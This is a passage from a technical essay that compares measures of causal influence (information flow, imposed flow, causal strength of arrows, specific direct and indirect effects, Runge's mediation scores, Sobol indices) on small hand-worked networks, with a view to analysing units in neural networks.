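| X and Y, given W | 0 | 0 |
| W and Z, given Y | 0 | 1 |

For mutual information, "given" means that we observe the node, and for information flow it means that we hold it fixed. In the first row, the shared bit comes from W. In the last row, observing Y reveals W, and Z is always 0, so there is nothing left to learn. If we instead force Y to 0, X still copies W and Z becomes equal to W, so all of W's information reaches Z.

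Without the intervention on Y, the total flow from W to Z is zero because the two routes cancel. Fixing Y therefore increases the flow from 0 to 1 bit, which could not happen with water in a pipe. Fixing a node can also reduce the flow. In another of the preprint's examples, the source is a pair of bits, one sent directly to the output and the other sent through an intermediate node. If the bits are fair and independent, the total flow is 2 bits, and fixing the intermediate node reduces it to 1 bit.

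The total flow from X to Z in the diamond is also zero, although flipping X always flips Z. When we force X to either value, Y still copies W, so Z is a fair coin flip both times. Averaging over W hides the effect of X. Holding Y fixed reveals it and gives a flow of 1 bit. Holding W fixed still gives zero flow, because X can then take only one value. The preprint claims that zero imposed flow implies causal independence as long as every value of the fixed nodes has positive probability. Holding W fixed is a counterexample, since both values of W have positive probability. The claim also needs X to take all its values while the other nodes stay fixed.

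### Two mechanisms with the same data

A modified diamond shows that the flow depends on how the output responds to combinations of inputs that never occur. W, X and Y are as before. In the first version, Z copies X. The mutual information between X and Z given Y is zero because Y reveals X, but the flow from X to Z with Y fixed is 1 bit.

In the second version, Z copies X when X and Y agree, and is a fair coin flip when they differ. Since they always agree in normal operation, both versions produce exactly the same data. To find the imposed flow in the second version, suppose we hold Y at 0:

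- X is 0 half the time, and Z is then 0 for certain.
- X is 1 the other half, and Z is then 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Overall, Z is 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. Knowing X reduces the average entropy to 0.5 bits. The difference is (3/4) log₂(4/3), or about 0.31 bits, and holding Y at 1 gives the same result. If we let Y vary, the flow from X to Z is only 0.19 bits.

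Passive observation cannot show whether the imposed flow is 1 bit or 0.31 bits. In a neural network we can find out by overwriting X and Y separately, but the result then depends partly on states that the intact network never enters. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises the general reservation that an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the measure describes flows in the undisturbed system. In the original diamond, Z never changes, yet the flow from W to Z with Y fixed is 1 bit. That number describes what the network can do, which is useful for understanding its mechanism but misleading as an account of its normal operation.

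The same paper points out that information flow does not obey a chain rule. Under the chain rule for mutual information, the information X and Y jointly carry about Z equals the information X carries plus what Y adds once we know X. In the original diamond, setting X and Y together to pairs that normally occur always gives Z = 0, so the joint flow is zero. The flow from X alone is also zero, but the flow from Y with X fixed is 1 bit. We therefore can't divide a total flow among several nodes as we would divide a variance.

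We also can't simply trace flows from node to node. Let X and U be independent fair bits, let M be the exclusive-or of X and U, and let Y be the exclusive-or of M and U. The two uses of U cancel, so Y always equals X, and the flow from X to Y is 1 bit, which can only pass through M. Yet the flow from X to M is zero, because M is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X is. The flow from M to Y is also zero, because Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever value M is set to. Keeping only the units with high flow would discard M, even though fixing M removes all of X's influence on Y.

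### When observation is enough

If X and Y have no common causes, information flow equals ordinary mutual information. To prove this, let U stand for everything random that affects Y other than through X, so that Y = f(X, U). With no common causes, X is independent of U, and

p(y | x) = P(f(x, U) = y | X = x) = P(f(x, U) = y) = p(y | do(x)).

The first step substitutes the observed value of X into the function. The second holds because X and U are independent, so learning X does not change the distribution of U. The third holds because setting X to x does not affect U. We can now replace every p(y | do(x)) in the flow formula with p(y | x). The denominator becomes Σ_x′ p(x′) p(y | x′), which is p(y), so the flow formula becomes the formula for mutual information.

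O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use Pearl's rules for exchanging interventions and observations to prove a more general version for their independent latent factors. The flow from some factors to the classifier's output, with other factors held fixed, equals the conditional mutual information between those factors and the output, given the fixed ones. They can therefore calculate the flow from ordinary samples of their generator.

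In a deterministic network without skip connections, a whole hidden layer also shares no causes with the output, because the input affects the output only through that layer. The layer's information flow to the output therefore equals their mutual information, which is the entropy of the output. The flow is the same for every hidden layer and for the complete input, so it can only distinguish parts of the network if we apply it to smaller pieces, such as single units. But units in the same layer usually respond to the same inputs, so a unit's flow to the output can differ from its mutual information with the output, and we have to intervene to measure the flow.

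### A rare cause

Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, and Y = X. Changing X from 0 to 1 changes Y from 0 to 1 every time, so the average causal effect is 1, the largest possible value. The flow is the entropy of X:

−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits.

Schamberg and colleagues give the example of winning the lottery. Winning greatly affects a person's spending, but so few people win that the lottery accounts for almost none of the variation in spending. Their specific total effects separate the size of an effect from how rarely it occurs. In the numerical example, setting X to 1 has an effect of 9.97 bits, and setting it to 0 has an effect of 0.0014 bits. The information flow is small because the first effect has a weight of only 0.001.

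Likewise, a hidden unit that is active on only one input in a thousand will have a flow close to zero, even if it determines the output whenever it is active.

### Choosing the distribution of the cause

The flow formula combines the channel from X to Y, which depends on the network and the distribution of its other inputs, with the distribution of X that we feed into that channel. Ay and Polani use the distribution X has in normal operation, but other choices are possible. *Measuring causal specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues) shows that a related measure, of how specific a cause is to its effects, is not well defined until we choose a distribution for the cause. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about causal measures more generally, because to apply them we have to specify what could have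 happened instead of the cause.

One alternative is to make every value of X equally likely. The resulting mutual information is called the effective information. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) applies effective information to the connections between a network's layers. Another is to choose the distribution that maximizes the flow. Shannon called this maximum the capacity of a channel.

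To compare the three, suppose X has several levels and Y is 1 only when X is at its top level. The top level occurs with probability 0.001 in normal operation. The table gives the flow in bits:

| Distribution of X | What the flow measures | 2 levels | 4 levels | 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Influence of the variation that normally occurs | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Uniform | Influence when all levels count equally | 1 | 0.81 | 0.011 |
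| Maximizing | Greatest influence that setting X could have | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) presents the uniform distribution as a way to make the result depend only on the causal mechanism. That is true once we fix the list of possible states, but the table shows how much the result depends on that list. The mechanism is the same in every column, and only the number of levels below the top one differs. Choosing the possible states is especially difficult for activations. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so a uniform distribution requires an arbitrary cutoff. Also, a distribution that is uniform in an activation is not uniform in its logarithm.

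Capacity does not change when we divide the ineffective values of X more finely. *Empowerment* (2013) uses capacity to measure how much an agent's actions could affect what its sensors later register. If each action has exactly one result, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. With noise, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm approaches the capacity by repeatedly improving the input distribution. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) draws the same analogy with channel capacity, and describes a system's causal capacity as the maximum of its effective information over different ways of intervening.

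Janzing and colleagues distinguish the factual influence of a cause, measured under its observed distribution, from its potential influence, measured by capacity. They prefer the observed distribution, partly because sparse data make it hard to estimate the effects of rare values. That reason matters less for a neural network, where we can set a unit to a rare value as often as we like. Their other reason, that capacity fully counts changes that seldom or never happen, still applies. The observed distribution is better for finding which units matter on ordinary inputs, and capacity is better for finding how far someone could control the output through a unit. In a noiseless network with continuous activations, either measure can be infinite.

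No distribution for X solves the problem of cancellation. In the diamond, the capacity from X to Z is zero, just like the flow. *Empowerment* describes an alternative that handles this case by finding the capacity separately for each state of the surroundings and then averaging. If we know W and choose X freely, Z determines X, so the average capacity is 1 bit.

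## How do information measures distinguish direct from indirect influence?

Information flow between two nodes combines every path from one to the other. Ay and Polani isolate the direct arrow by holding the other nodes fixed, but this can give zero for an arrow the network relies on. In the small network with the skip connection, M always equals X, and Y = X + M. When X is held fixed, M can take only one value, so the imposed flow from M to Y is zero.

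Janzing and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting the arrow instead of fixing the nodes around it. Schamberg and colleagues still focus on nodes, but split the effect of each value of X into direct and indirect parts.

### Five postulates for the strength of an arrow

Every causal graph leaves out some weak links, so whoever draws one has to decide which arrows are weak enough to omit. Janzing and colleagues propose five postulates for a measure that could settle this:

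- Markov condition: if a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them must still fit the data. Once we know a variable's remaining direct causes, the variable must be independent of everything except its own effects.
- Mutual information: if X → Y is the whole graph, the arrow's strength is the mutual information between X and Y.
- Locality: the strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes. It makes no difference which of them affects which.
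- Lower bound: the strength of X → Y is at least the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes, because the arrow is the only source of that dependence.
- Heredity: if a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

### Cutting an arrow

Janzing and colleagues think of an arrow from X to Y as a wire that carries X's value to Y. They cut the wire and feed the open end random values drawn from X's distribution, independently of everything else. Other nodes that depend on X still receive its real value. They choose this distribution because it is the only one that someone with access to just the wire could observe.

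One example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also more likely to request it. Cutting the arrow from a person's vaccination decision to infection means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. The arrow is strong if random allocation greatly changes the probability of infection for people of a given age who made a given decision.

The causal strength of an arrow is the relative entropy between the original distribution P and the distribution after the cut:

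C(X → Y) = D(P ‖ P_cut) = Σ p(x, z, y) log [ p(y | x, z) / Σ_x′ p(x′) p(y | x′, z) ],

where Z stands for the other direct causes of Y. In a neural network, we can make the cut by replacing X with its value from another random input, but only where Y reads it.

If we cut the arrow from M to Y in the small network, Y becomes X plus a random bit. When X = 1, for example, Y was always 2, and it is now 1 or 2 with equal probability. Every output that occurs in the intact network has its conditional probability halved, so the arrow has a strength of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The same calculation gives 1 bit for the arrow from X to Y. The other measures give different results, in bits:

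| Arrow | Conditional mutual information | Imposed information flow | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M → Y | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a linear model with Gaussian noise, if X is the only cause of Y and accounts for a share r of Y's variance, the causal strength of the arrow from X to Y is −½ log₂(1 − r) bits. The strength is 1 bit when the share is 75%, and it grows without limit as the share approaches 100%.

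### Why correlated causes look weak

Conditional mutual information measures the effect of ignoring an arrow rather than cutting it. Ignoring X → Y means predicting Y from Z alone, which is equivalent to replacing the X input to Y with values drawn from the distribution of X given the current value of Z. If Z almost determines X, these values nearly always match the real ones, so the arrow appears to have little effect.

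Janzing and colleagues prove that the two quantities differ by another relative entropy:

C(X → Y) = I(X;Y|Z) + D(P(Y|Z) ‖ P_cut(Y|Z)).

The last term is never negative, so conditional mutual information can underestimate but never overestimate causal strength. If X and Z are independent, the last term is zero and the two measures are equal.

Causal strength can be much larger than conditional mutual information. Suppose X is a fair bit, M copies X, Y copies M, and each copy is wrong 1% of the time. The conditional mutual information between M and Y given X is only 0.06 bits, because X already predicts Y well. The additional term is 0.86 bits, so the arrow from M to Y has a causal strength of 0.92 bits. As the error rate falls to zero, the conditional mutual information falls to zero and the causal strength rises to 1 bit.

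The same problem affects transfer entropy, a common measure of influence between time series. Transfer entropy is the information that one series' past provides about another's next value, beyond what the second series' own past provides. Janzing and colleagues consider two binary series that repeatedly copy each other with a 1% error rate. The transfer entropy is 0.06 bits and the causal strength is 0.92 bits. The two differ for the same reason as in the chain.

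Measures based on conditioning are still used. *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) describes causation entropy, an extension of transfer entropy that also conditions on third variables to separate direct from indirect interactions. *Directed Information* (2026) describes a procedure that adjusts for common causes and then uses conditional mutual information to measure the strength of causal relations. A zero from either approach could mean that there is no direct influence, or that the causes are too closely correlated for conditioning to reveal the influence.

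### Cutting several arrows

To measure the strength of a set of arrows, Janzing and colleagues cut them all and feed each open end an independent random value. The result can differ greatly from the sum of the individual strengths. Suppose three units copy the same fair random bit and a fourth unit takes their majority vote. Cutting one arrow into the fourth unit changes nothing, because the other two outvote the random value, so testing the arrows one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Cutting two gives a strength of 0.42 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit.

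Cutting more arrows can also produce a smaller measured effect. Suppose X always equals Z, and Y is their exclusive-or, so Y is always 0. If Z is 0 in 90% of cases, cutting either arrow into Y gives 0.47 bits, but cutting both gives only 0.29. With both arrows cut, Y receives two independent random inputs, which agree 82% of the time. With one cut, Y receives a random input and a real value, which agree only 10% of the time when the real value is 1, and relative entropy rises steeply when a match is that unlikely.

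The combined causal strength of the arrows leaving a source can exceed the source's entropy. If ten units each copy one fair bit, the ten arrows have a combined strength of 10 bits, although the source has only 1 bit of entropy. Causal strength therefore measures how much cutting the arrows disrupts the network, and we can't interpret it as an amount of information about the source.

### Objections to information flow

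Janzing and colleagues first object that the total flow can be zero even when the graph needs the arrow. If Y is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, X and Z, the flow from X to Y is zero, as it was from X to Z in the diamond. But removing the arrow from X to Y would violate the Markov condition, because Y depends on X once we know Z. The average causal effect has the same problem.

Schamberg and colleagues reply that causal strength is a measure of edges and information flow a measure of nodes. The total flow measures whether setting X, without intervening on anything else, changes the distribution of Y. For this network, zero is the correct total flow, and 1 bit is the correct strength for the arrow. Janzing and colleagues themselves write that they don't expect every reasonable measure to satisfy their postulates, and that the right measure may depend on its purpose. Their objection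 shows that a total flow of zero doesn't justify deleting an arrow, but not that information flow fails as a measure of total influence.

*Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) calls it seemingly contradictory for a variable to have a direct effect but no total effect. It proposes that a variable should have a direct effect only if changing it affects the outcome no matter which other variables, if any, we hold fixed. Under that rule, neither input to an exclusive-or gate with independent fair inputs would be a direct cause of its output, even though the output depends on both. Using separate measures for nodes and arrows avoids this result.

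The second objection is to the imposed flow, where the distinction between nodes and arrows is a weaker defense. With all the other nodes fixed, the imposed flow is supposed to isolate a single arrow, so we can reasonably expect locality. Yet the table above gives 1 bit for X → Y and 0 bits for M → Y, although X and M enter Y = X + M in the same way. The values differ only because X affects M and not the reverse. Drawing M from its usual distribution after fixing X would give 1 bit for both arrows.

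Schamberg and colleagues show how closely related the two measures are when X affects Y both directly and through M, with no other variables. For particular values x and m, they define a specific controlled direct effect:

D( p(Y | do(x), do(m)) ‖ Σ_x′ p(x′) p(Y | do(x′), do(m)) ).

The imposed flow from X to Y with M fixed is the average of this quantity when we draw x and m independently. The causal strength of X → Y is the average of the same quantity over the pairs of x and m that occur together in the intact network.

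The second mechanism from the modified diamond shows the difference. M copies a fair bit X, and Y copies X unless X and M differ, in which case Y is a fair coin flip. The specific effect is 0.42 bits for each pair that agrees and 0.21 bits for each pair that differs, and averaging all four pairs gives the imposed flow of 0.31 bits. The causal strength is 0.42 bits because X and M always agree in normal operation. This value still depends on how Y would respond if they differed, because the second distribution in the formula includes those responses.

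### Total, direct and indirect effects of one value

Neither measure gives the natural direct and indirect effects that Pearl defined. The imposed flow requires an experimenter to set the mediator, so it can give only a controlled direct effect. Schamberg and colleagues use the example of a birth control pill to show that causal strength can miss cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is also a risk factor. If the two effects cancel, the total effect is zero. But if we define the total effect as the strength of all the arrows, then by heredity it must be positive whenever the direct arrow has positive strength.

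Schamberg and colleagues therefore add a direct and an indirect counterpart to the specific total effect of a value x. Each of the three is the relative entropy between p(Y | do(x)) and a second distribution:

- specific total effect: Σ_x′ p(x′) p(Y | do(x′))
- specific natural direct effect: Σ_x′,m p(x′) p(m | do(x)) p(Y | do(x′), m)
- specific natural indirect effect: Σ_x′,m p(x′) p(m | do(x′)) p(Y | do(x), m)

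Here x′ is a value drawn from the usual distribution of X. For the direct effect, M keeps the distribution it has under x, while Y receives x′ along the direct arrow. For the indirect effect, Y receives x directly, while M responds to x′. Pearl's effects need a baseline value of X. The baseline here is the usual distribution of X, which Schamberg and colleagues call "the course of nature".

These measures use relative entropy because a change in entropy can miss a large effect. In one example, Y is 1 with probability 0.2 overall but 0.8 when X = 1. The change in the entropy of Y is zero, but the relative entropy between the two distributions is 1.2 bits.

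Their first theorem states that the average specific total effect is Ay and Polani's information flow, as the flow formula already showed. This average does not equal the causal strength of any set of arrows.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. All three are relative entropies, so they can't be negative, and opposing direct and indirect effects can each be large while the total is zero. A backup mechanism also breaks the sum. Let X be a fair bit, M = X and Y = max(X, M). The effects, in bits, are:

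| Value of X | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When X = 1, replacing either X or M with a random value changes nothing, because the other one still makes Y equal 1. When X = 0, replacing either one makes Y uncertain. So the two parts sum to less than the total effect when X = 1 and more than the total when X = 0. Both parts also differ from Pearl's pure effects. Pearl starts with everything at the baseline and changes one route, whereas these formulas start with everything at x and return one route to the baseline, so each part includes the mediated interaction.

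The formulas can also give false effects when M and Y share another cause. Suppose U is 1 in 10% of cases, M is the exclusive-or of U and a fair bit X, and Y = U. X has no influence on Y, so its total effect is zero. But the formulas for the direct and indirect effects both give 0.53 bits, because they use the distribution of Y after observing M, and M carries information about U. This situation is common in neural networks, where units usually respond to the same input. Schamberg and colleagues also define versions that condition on the other causes, and in this example conditioning on U removes the false effects.

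### A chain reaction

Schamberg and colleagues use the noisy chain X → M → Y to show how conditioning on earlier causes changes the measured effect of a mediator. With an error rate of 1%, each value of X has a total effect of 0.86 bits on Y, all of it indirect. To measure the effect of M given X, they compare setting M with letting M respond to that value of X. The effect is 0.004 bits if M is set to the same value as X, and 5.5 bits if M is set to the opposite value.

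They interpret a mediator that passes on its input as part of a chain reaction that X started, so it deserves little credit for the result, whereas a mediator that departs from its input has an effect of its own. As the error rate approaches zero, the effect of passing on the input goes to zero and the effect of departing from it goes to infinity. At an error rate of zero, however, the mediator departs from its input only under an intervention.

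Averaged over the values M normally takes, the effect is 0.06 bits, the same as the conditional mutual information that Janzing and colleagues reject as too low. This version of the measure violates locality, because the effect of M depends on M's own cause. Schamberg and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that their perspective is the correct one. Like intrinsic causal contributions, the measure captures what M adds. Causal strength instead captures what M transmits, which is what someone needs to know when deciding which unit to remove from a network.

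Measuring the effect of each value of a cause separately can also reveal a rare but strong effect. In another example, Y usually follows X, but when a second cause Z is 1, which happens 10% of the time, Y is a fair coin flip. The arrow from Z to Y has a strength of only about 0.06 bits, but given X, the specific effect is about 0.5 bits for Z = 1 and 0.01 bits for Z = 0. In a network, Z could be a unit that occasionally switches off another unit's influence.

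Schamberg and colleagues applied the measures to 9,840 two-week temperature averages from climate simulations of the Pacific Northwest. They normalized each effect by dividing it by the sum of the effect and the entropy remaining after the intervention. The total effect of an El Niño phase was roughly three times the average over all phases. Effects that passed through earlier temperatures were small, and the confidence interval excluded zero only for El Niño. They note that their estimators and significance tests still lack a formal analysis.

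### Scoring the mediators in a time series

Researchers who study the climate or the brain often can't intervene, but may still want to know which intermediate process carries an influence. Runge (2016), in *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems*, uses conditional mutual information for this. The method first estimates a causal graph from the time series, with a separate node for each variable at each time. It then measures how much of the new information entering X at one time reaches Y later, over all directed paths.

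Runge isolates the new information by conditioning on the direct causes of X. A second version also conditions on outside influences that affect Y or the processes along the paths. The score of a mediator M is the transfer from X to Y minus the transfer that remains after also conditioning on M. If M carries the entire influence, its score equals the whole transfer. If M counteracts the direct influence, conditioning on M can increase the transfer, which makes M's score negative.

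For a linear example, let M = aX + noise and Y = cX + bM + noise, where X and both noise terms are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The transfer from X to Y, in bits, is

½ log₂(1 + (c + ab)² / (1 + b²)).

If a, b and c are all 1, the transfer is 0.79 bits. Conditioning on M reduces it to 0.29 bits, so M's score is the difference, 0.50 bits. If c = −ab, the two paths cancel and the transfer is zero. Some transfer remains after conditioning on M, so M's score is negative.

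The score depends on the same kind of conditioning that makes correlated causes look weak. If M is almost an exact copy of X, conditioning on M removes almost all the transfer. The score then counts nearly all the influence as passing through M, even if b is close to zero and X influences Y directly. Activations in a neural network can be this closely related, so a high score there would not show that M influences Y.

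Runge proves that the second version of the transfer depends only on the mechanism between X and Y if the effects along the paths are linear and outside influences add to them. When Y depends on the product of X and M, outside influences can no longer be separated from the mechanism. The measures still describe how much information reaches Y, but their values are hard to relate to the underlying equations.

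Using data from four locations in Eastern Europe, Runge examined how air pressure at one location influenced pressure at another three days later. On a scale from 0 to 1, the transfer was 0.22. The other two locations, which lie in sequence on the same path, scored 0.13 and 0.12 as mediators, while earlier values at the first and last locations scored 0.21 and 0.20. These scores overlap because several mediators can carry the same information, so they can't be read as shares of the total.

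In a deterministic network, the transfer from a hidden unit is always zero, because conditioning on the unit's direct causes fixes its value and no new information enters there. Applying the method to such a unit would require adding noise or, as Ay and Polani do, setting its value by intervention.

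## Which measures detect the influence in small networks that can be worked out by hand?

We can test a measure of influence on a network small enough that we can see every effect directly. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) works through candidate definitions and counterexamples to arrive at a definition based on conditional mutual information. For each definition it examines, a follow-up, *How else can we define Information Flow*, gives examples where the flow takes a non-intuitive path. Such examples show what each measure misses, but they don't single out a best one.

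The five networks below have no internal noise, and in each we measure the influence of X on Y. In the exclusive-or, the product and the square, X affects Y only directly. In the other two, a hidden unit M copies X, so X also affects Y through M.

### Exclusive or

Let X and Z be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If we force X to either value, Z still makes Y a fair coin flip:

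E[Y | do(X = 0)] = E[Y | do(X = 1)] = 1/2.

The average causal effect is therefore 0. The first-order Sobol index is also 0, because the mean of Y doesn't vary with X. Y has an entropy of 1 bit whether or not we know the setting of X, so the information flow is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

The total Sobol index gives the opposite answer, 1. If we redraw X and keep Z, X changes half the time, and each change moves Y by 1. The average squared change is 1/2, and half of that is 1/4, which is the whole variance of Y.

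Holding Z fixed also reveals the influence, because Y then equals X or its opposite, so the imposed flow is 1 bit. If we instead cut the arrow from X to Y and feed in a random bit, an output that was certain now has probability 1/2, so the causal strength is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

The failure can also occur when Z is biased. If Z is 1 in 40% of cases, the average causal effect of X is 0.2, its first-order index is 0.04 and its flow is 0.03 bits. Flipping X still flips Y every time, and the total index, the imposed flow and the causal strength all remain 1.

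### A change in spread

Now let Y = XZ, where X is 1 or 2, Z is −1 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. Setting X to 1 gives outputs of −1 and 1, and setting it to 2 gives −2 and 2. The mean output is 0 in both cases, so the average causal effect and the first-order index are again 0.

Information flow detects the change in spread. When we set X at random, Y has four equally likely values and an entropy of 2 bits. Once we know X, two values remain and the entropy is 1 bit, so the flow is 1 bit. The imposed flow and the causal strength are also 1 bit, because X and Z are independent and we can work out X from Y once we know Z.

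The total Sobol index of X is 0.1, which is positive but small. Redrawing X changes Y by 1 in half of the cases, so the average squared change is 0.5, and half of that is 0.25. Dividing by the variance of Y, which is the average of X², or 2.5, gives 0.1.

For Z, the flow is also 1 bit, but the total index is 1. The flow is the same for both inputs because each gives the same amount of information about which of the four outputs will occur. The variance shares differ by a factor of ten because Z moves the output by 2 or 4, while X moves it by only 1. The variance shares are the better measure when the size of the output's changes matters.

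The choice of output can also change whether the average causal effect detects the influence of X. If we measure the effect of X on Y² instead of Y, changing X raises the average of Y² from 1 to 4, an effect of 3. If we keep only the sign of Y, as a classifier with a threshold at zero would, the output equals Z and X has no influence under any of the measures.

### A U-shaped response

Let Y = X², with X equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The average causal effect is 0 if we compare −1 with 1, and 1 if we compare 0 with 1. X determines Y completely, so the first-order and total Sobol indices are both 1.

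Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, and knowing X leaves no uncertainty. The flow is therefore

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

X has an entropy of 1.58 bits. The difference of 0.67 bits is the information in the sign of X, which squaring removes. There are no other nodes to hold fixed, so the imposed flow and the causal strength of the only arrow both equal the total flow.

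### Cancelling paths

Let X be a fair bit, M = X and Y = X − M. Y is always 0, so the total effect and the information flow are both 0. The variance of Y is also 0, so the Sobol indices are undefined.

Activation patching separates the two paths. Setting X to 1 while holding M at its baseline of 0 gives Y = 1, so the pure direct effect is 1. Leaving X at 0 while setting M to 1 gives Y = −1, so the pure indirect effect is −1. The two effects sum to the total effect of 0 because there is no mediated interaction.

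The information measures also detect the direct path if we intervene on more than X. With M held fixed, the imposed flow from X is 1 bit. If we cut the arrow from X to Y, Y stays 0 only half the time, so the arrow's strength is 1 bit. The arrow from M to Y has the same strength. The combined strength of the two arrows is also 1 bit rather than 2, because when both are cut, the two independent random bits still agree half the time.

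A search through the hidden units would find M even without holding anything fixed. Forcing M from 0 to 1 lowers the average output by 1, and the flow from M to Y is 0.5 bits. So M measurably influences the output, although the input that determines M does not.

Trained networks are unlikely to cancel a signal exactly. If Y = X − 0.9M, the output is 0 when X is 0 and 0.1 when X is 1. The total effect is 0.1, but the flow rises from 0 to 1 bit because the two outputs are distinct. The Sobol indices become 1 because X accounts for all of the small variance that remains. Only the average causal effect shows that the two paths still nearly cancel, because it is measured in the output's units.

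### A multiplication gate

Let M = X again, but let Y = XM. Since X is either 0 or 1, Y = X. Every measure of the total influence detects it, as the total effect is 1, both Sobol indices are 1 and the flow is 1 bit.

The total effect is difficult to divide into direct and indirect parts. Changing X while M stays at 0 leaves Y at 0, and so does changing M while X stays at 0. The pure direct and pure indirect effects are therefore both 0, and the entire total effect is mediated interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* cites a medical example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them, and neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone.

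Pearl's theorem from the section on mediated effects still gives the total effect. With M held at 1, switching X from 1 back to 0 changes Y by −1. Subtracting this change from the indirect effect gives 0 − (−1) = 1.

Splitting the direct effect further shows how much it depends on the mediator's value. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a four-way decomposition by VanderWeele, which divides the pure direct effect into a controlled direct effect, with M held at a chosen value, and a "reference interaction". The reference interaction corrects for the difference between the chosen value and M's own baseline. In the multiplication gate, both parts are 0 when M is held at 0, and they are 1 and −1 when M is held at 1, so the pure direct effect is 0 either way. A researcher who measured only the controlled direct effect at M = 1 would report a direct effect as large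 as the total effect.

The imposed flow averages over these two settings, each with a weight of 1/2. The flow is 0 bits when we hold M at 0, because X has no effect, and 1 bit when we hold M at 1, because Y equals X, so the average is 0.5 bits. The causal strength of the arrow from X to Y is also 0.5 bits, since cutting the arrow changes nothing when M is 0 and makes Y uncertain when M is 1.

The arrow from M to Y also has a strength of 0.5 bits, but cutting both arrows gives 1.21 bits. With two random inputs, Y is 1 only a quarter of the time, so the cut makes the normal output for X = 1 much less likely. The pair's strength is greater than the sum of the two arrows' strengths here, whereas it was less than the sum in the cancelling network.

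### The results side by side

The table gives each measure of the influence of X on Y. Flow and strength are in bits, and a dash means the network has no mediator.

| Measure | X xor Z | XZ | X² | X − M | XM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| Total Sobol index | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| Information flow | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 |
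| Imposed flow, other nodes fixed | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Causal strength of X → Y | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pure direct effect | – | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect | – | – | – | −1 | 0 |
| Mediated interaction | – | – | – | 0 | 1 |

### Does information flow succeed where the others fail?

Of the five networks, only the product XZ clearly supports O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' 2020 argument for rejecting the average causal effect and analysis of variance in favor of information flow. In that network, the curve of means is flat and the first-order index is 0, but the information flow is 1 bit. The square is evidence only against comparing two values of X, since the full curve and the first-order index both detect X's influence. The total Sobol index detects the influence in both networks, so their objection to analysis of variance applies only to first-order indices.

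Information flow from a single node fails on the exclusive-or, as do the two measures it was supposed to improve on. Janzing and colleagues use this gate as an objection to all three measures, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite their work against the other two.

Even the advantage on the product network depends on the output being numerical. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measure the flow to a class label, and their formula averages each class's probability over the other factors before computing entropy. Suppose one latent factor controls how confident a classifier is, and another controls which class it favors. At low confidence, the probability of "cat" is 0.4 or 0.6, and at high confidence it is 0.1 or 0.9, with the two values equally likely in each case. The average is 0.5 at both levels, so the flow from the confidence factor to the label is zero, but the factor's total Sobol index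 for the probability of "cat" is 0.26.

More generally, the flow to a label is positive exactly when the average probability of some class changes with the factor. The average causal effect compares these same averages, so if we plot it as one curve per class, at least one curve varies whenever the flow is positive, and all are flat otherwise. First-order indices for the class probabilities are positive in the same cases. So in the setting for which O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose it, information flow detects no influence that a full set of these curves would miss. It does combine all the classes into a single number, which is convenient when training a generator to maximize it.

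### Measuring several nodes together

Their method partly handles the exclusive-or because it measures the flow from a whole set of latent factors at once. If the set contains both X and Z, the flow to Y is 1 bit. An appendix to the paper shows that the joint flow equals the average flow from a single factor plus the average information that the remaining factors add once we know that factor. For the exclusive-or, the first average is 0 and the second is 1 bit.

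The appendix also considers holding the other factors fixed. If X is the only factor under study and Z is held fixed, X's flow rises from 0 to 1 bit. The increase is the mutual information between X and Z once we know Y. X and Z are independent, but Y shows whether they match, so once we know Y, each reveals the other. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate this pattern with an auction where paintings sell because of their beauty or their historical value. If a painting sold and has no historical value, it is probably beautiful, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general. The researchers don't necessarily expect learned factors to follow this pattern, and their main measure leaves out this mutual information.

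A learned generator can sometimes avoid the problem in another way. Because X and Z are independent fair bits, whether they differ is also a fair bit, independent of Z. If the generator learns this new bit and Z as its factors, the new bit determines Y by itself and has a flow of 1 bit. A researcher studying the existing units of a trained network can't redefine them as easily, because that would change the question from which units matter to which combinations of units matter.

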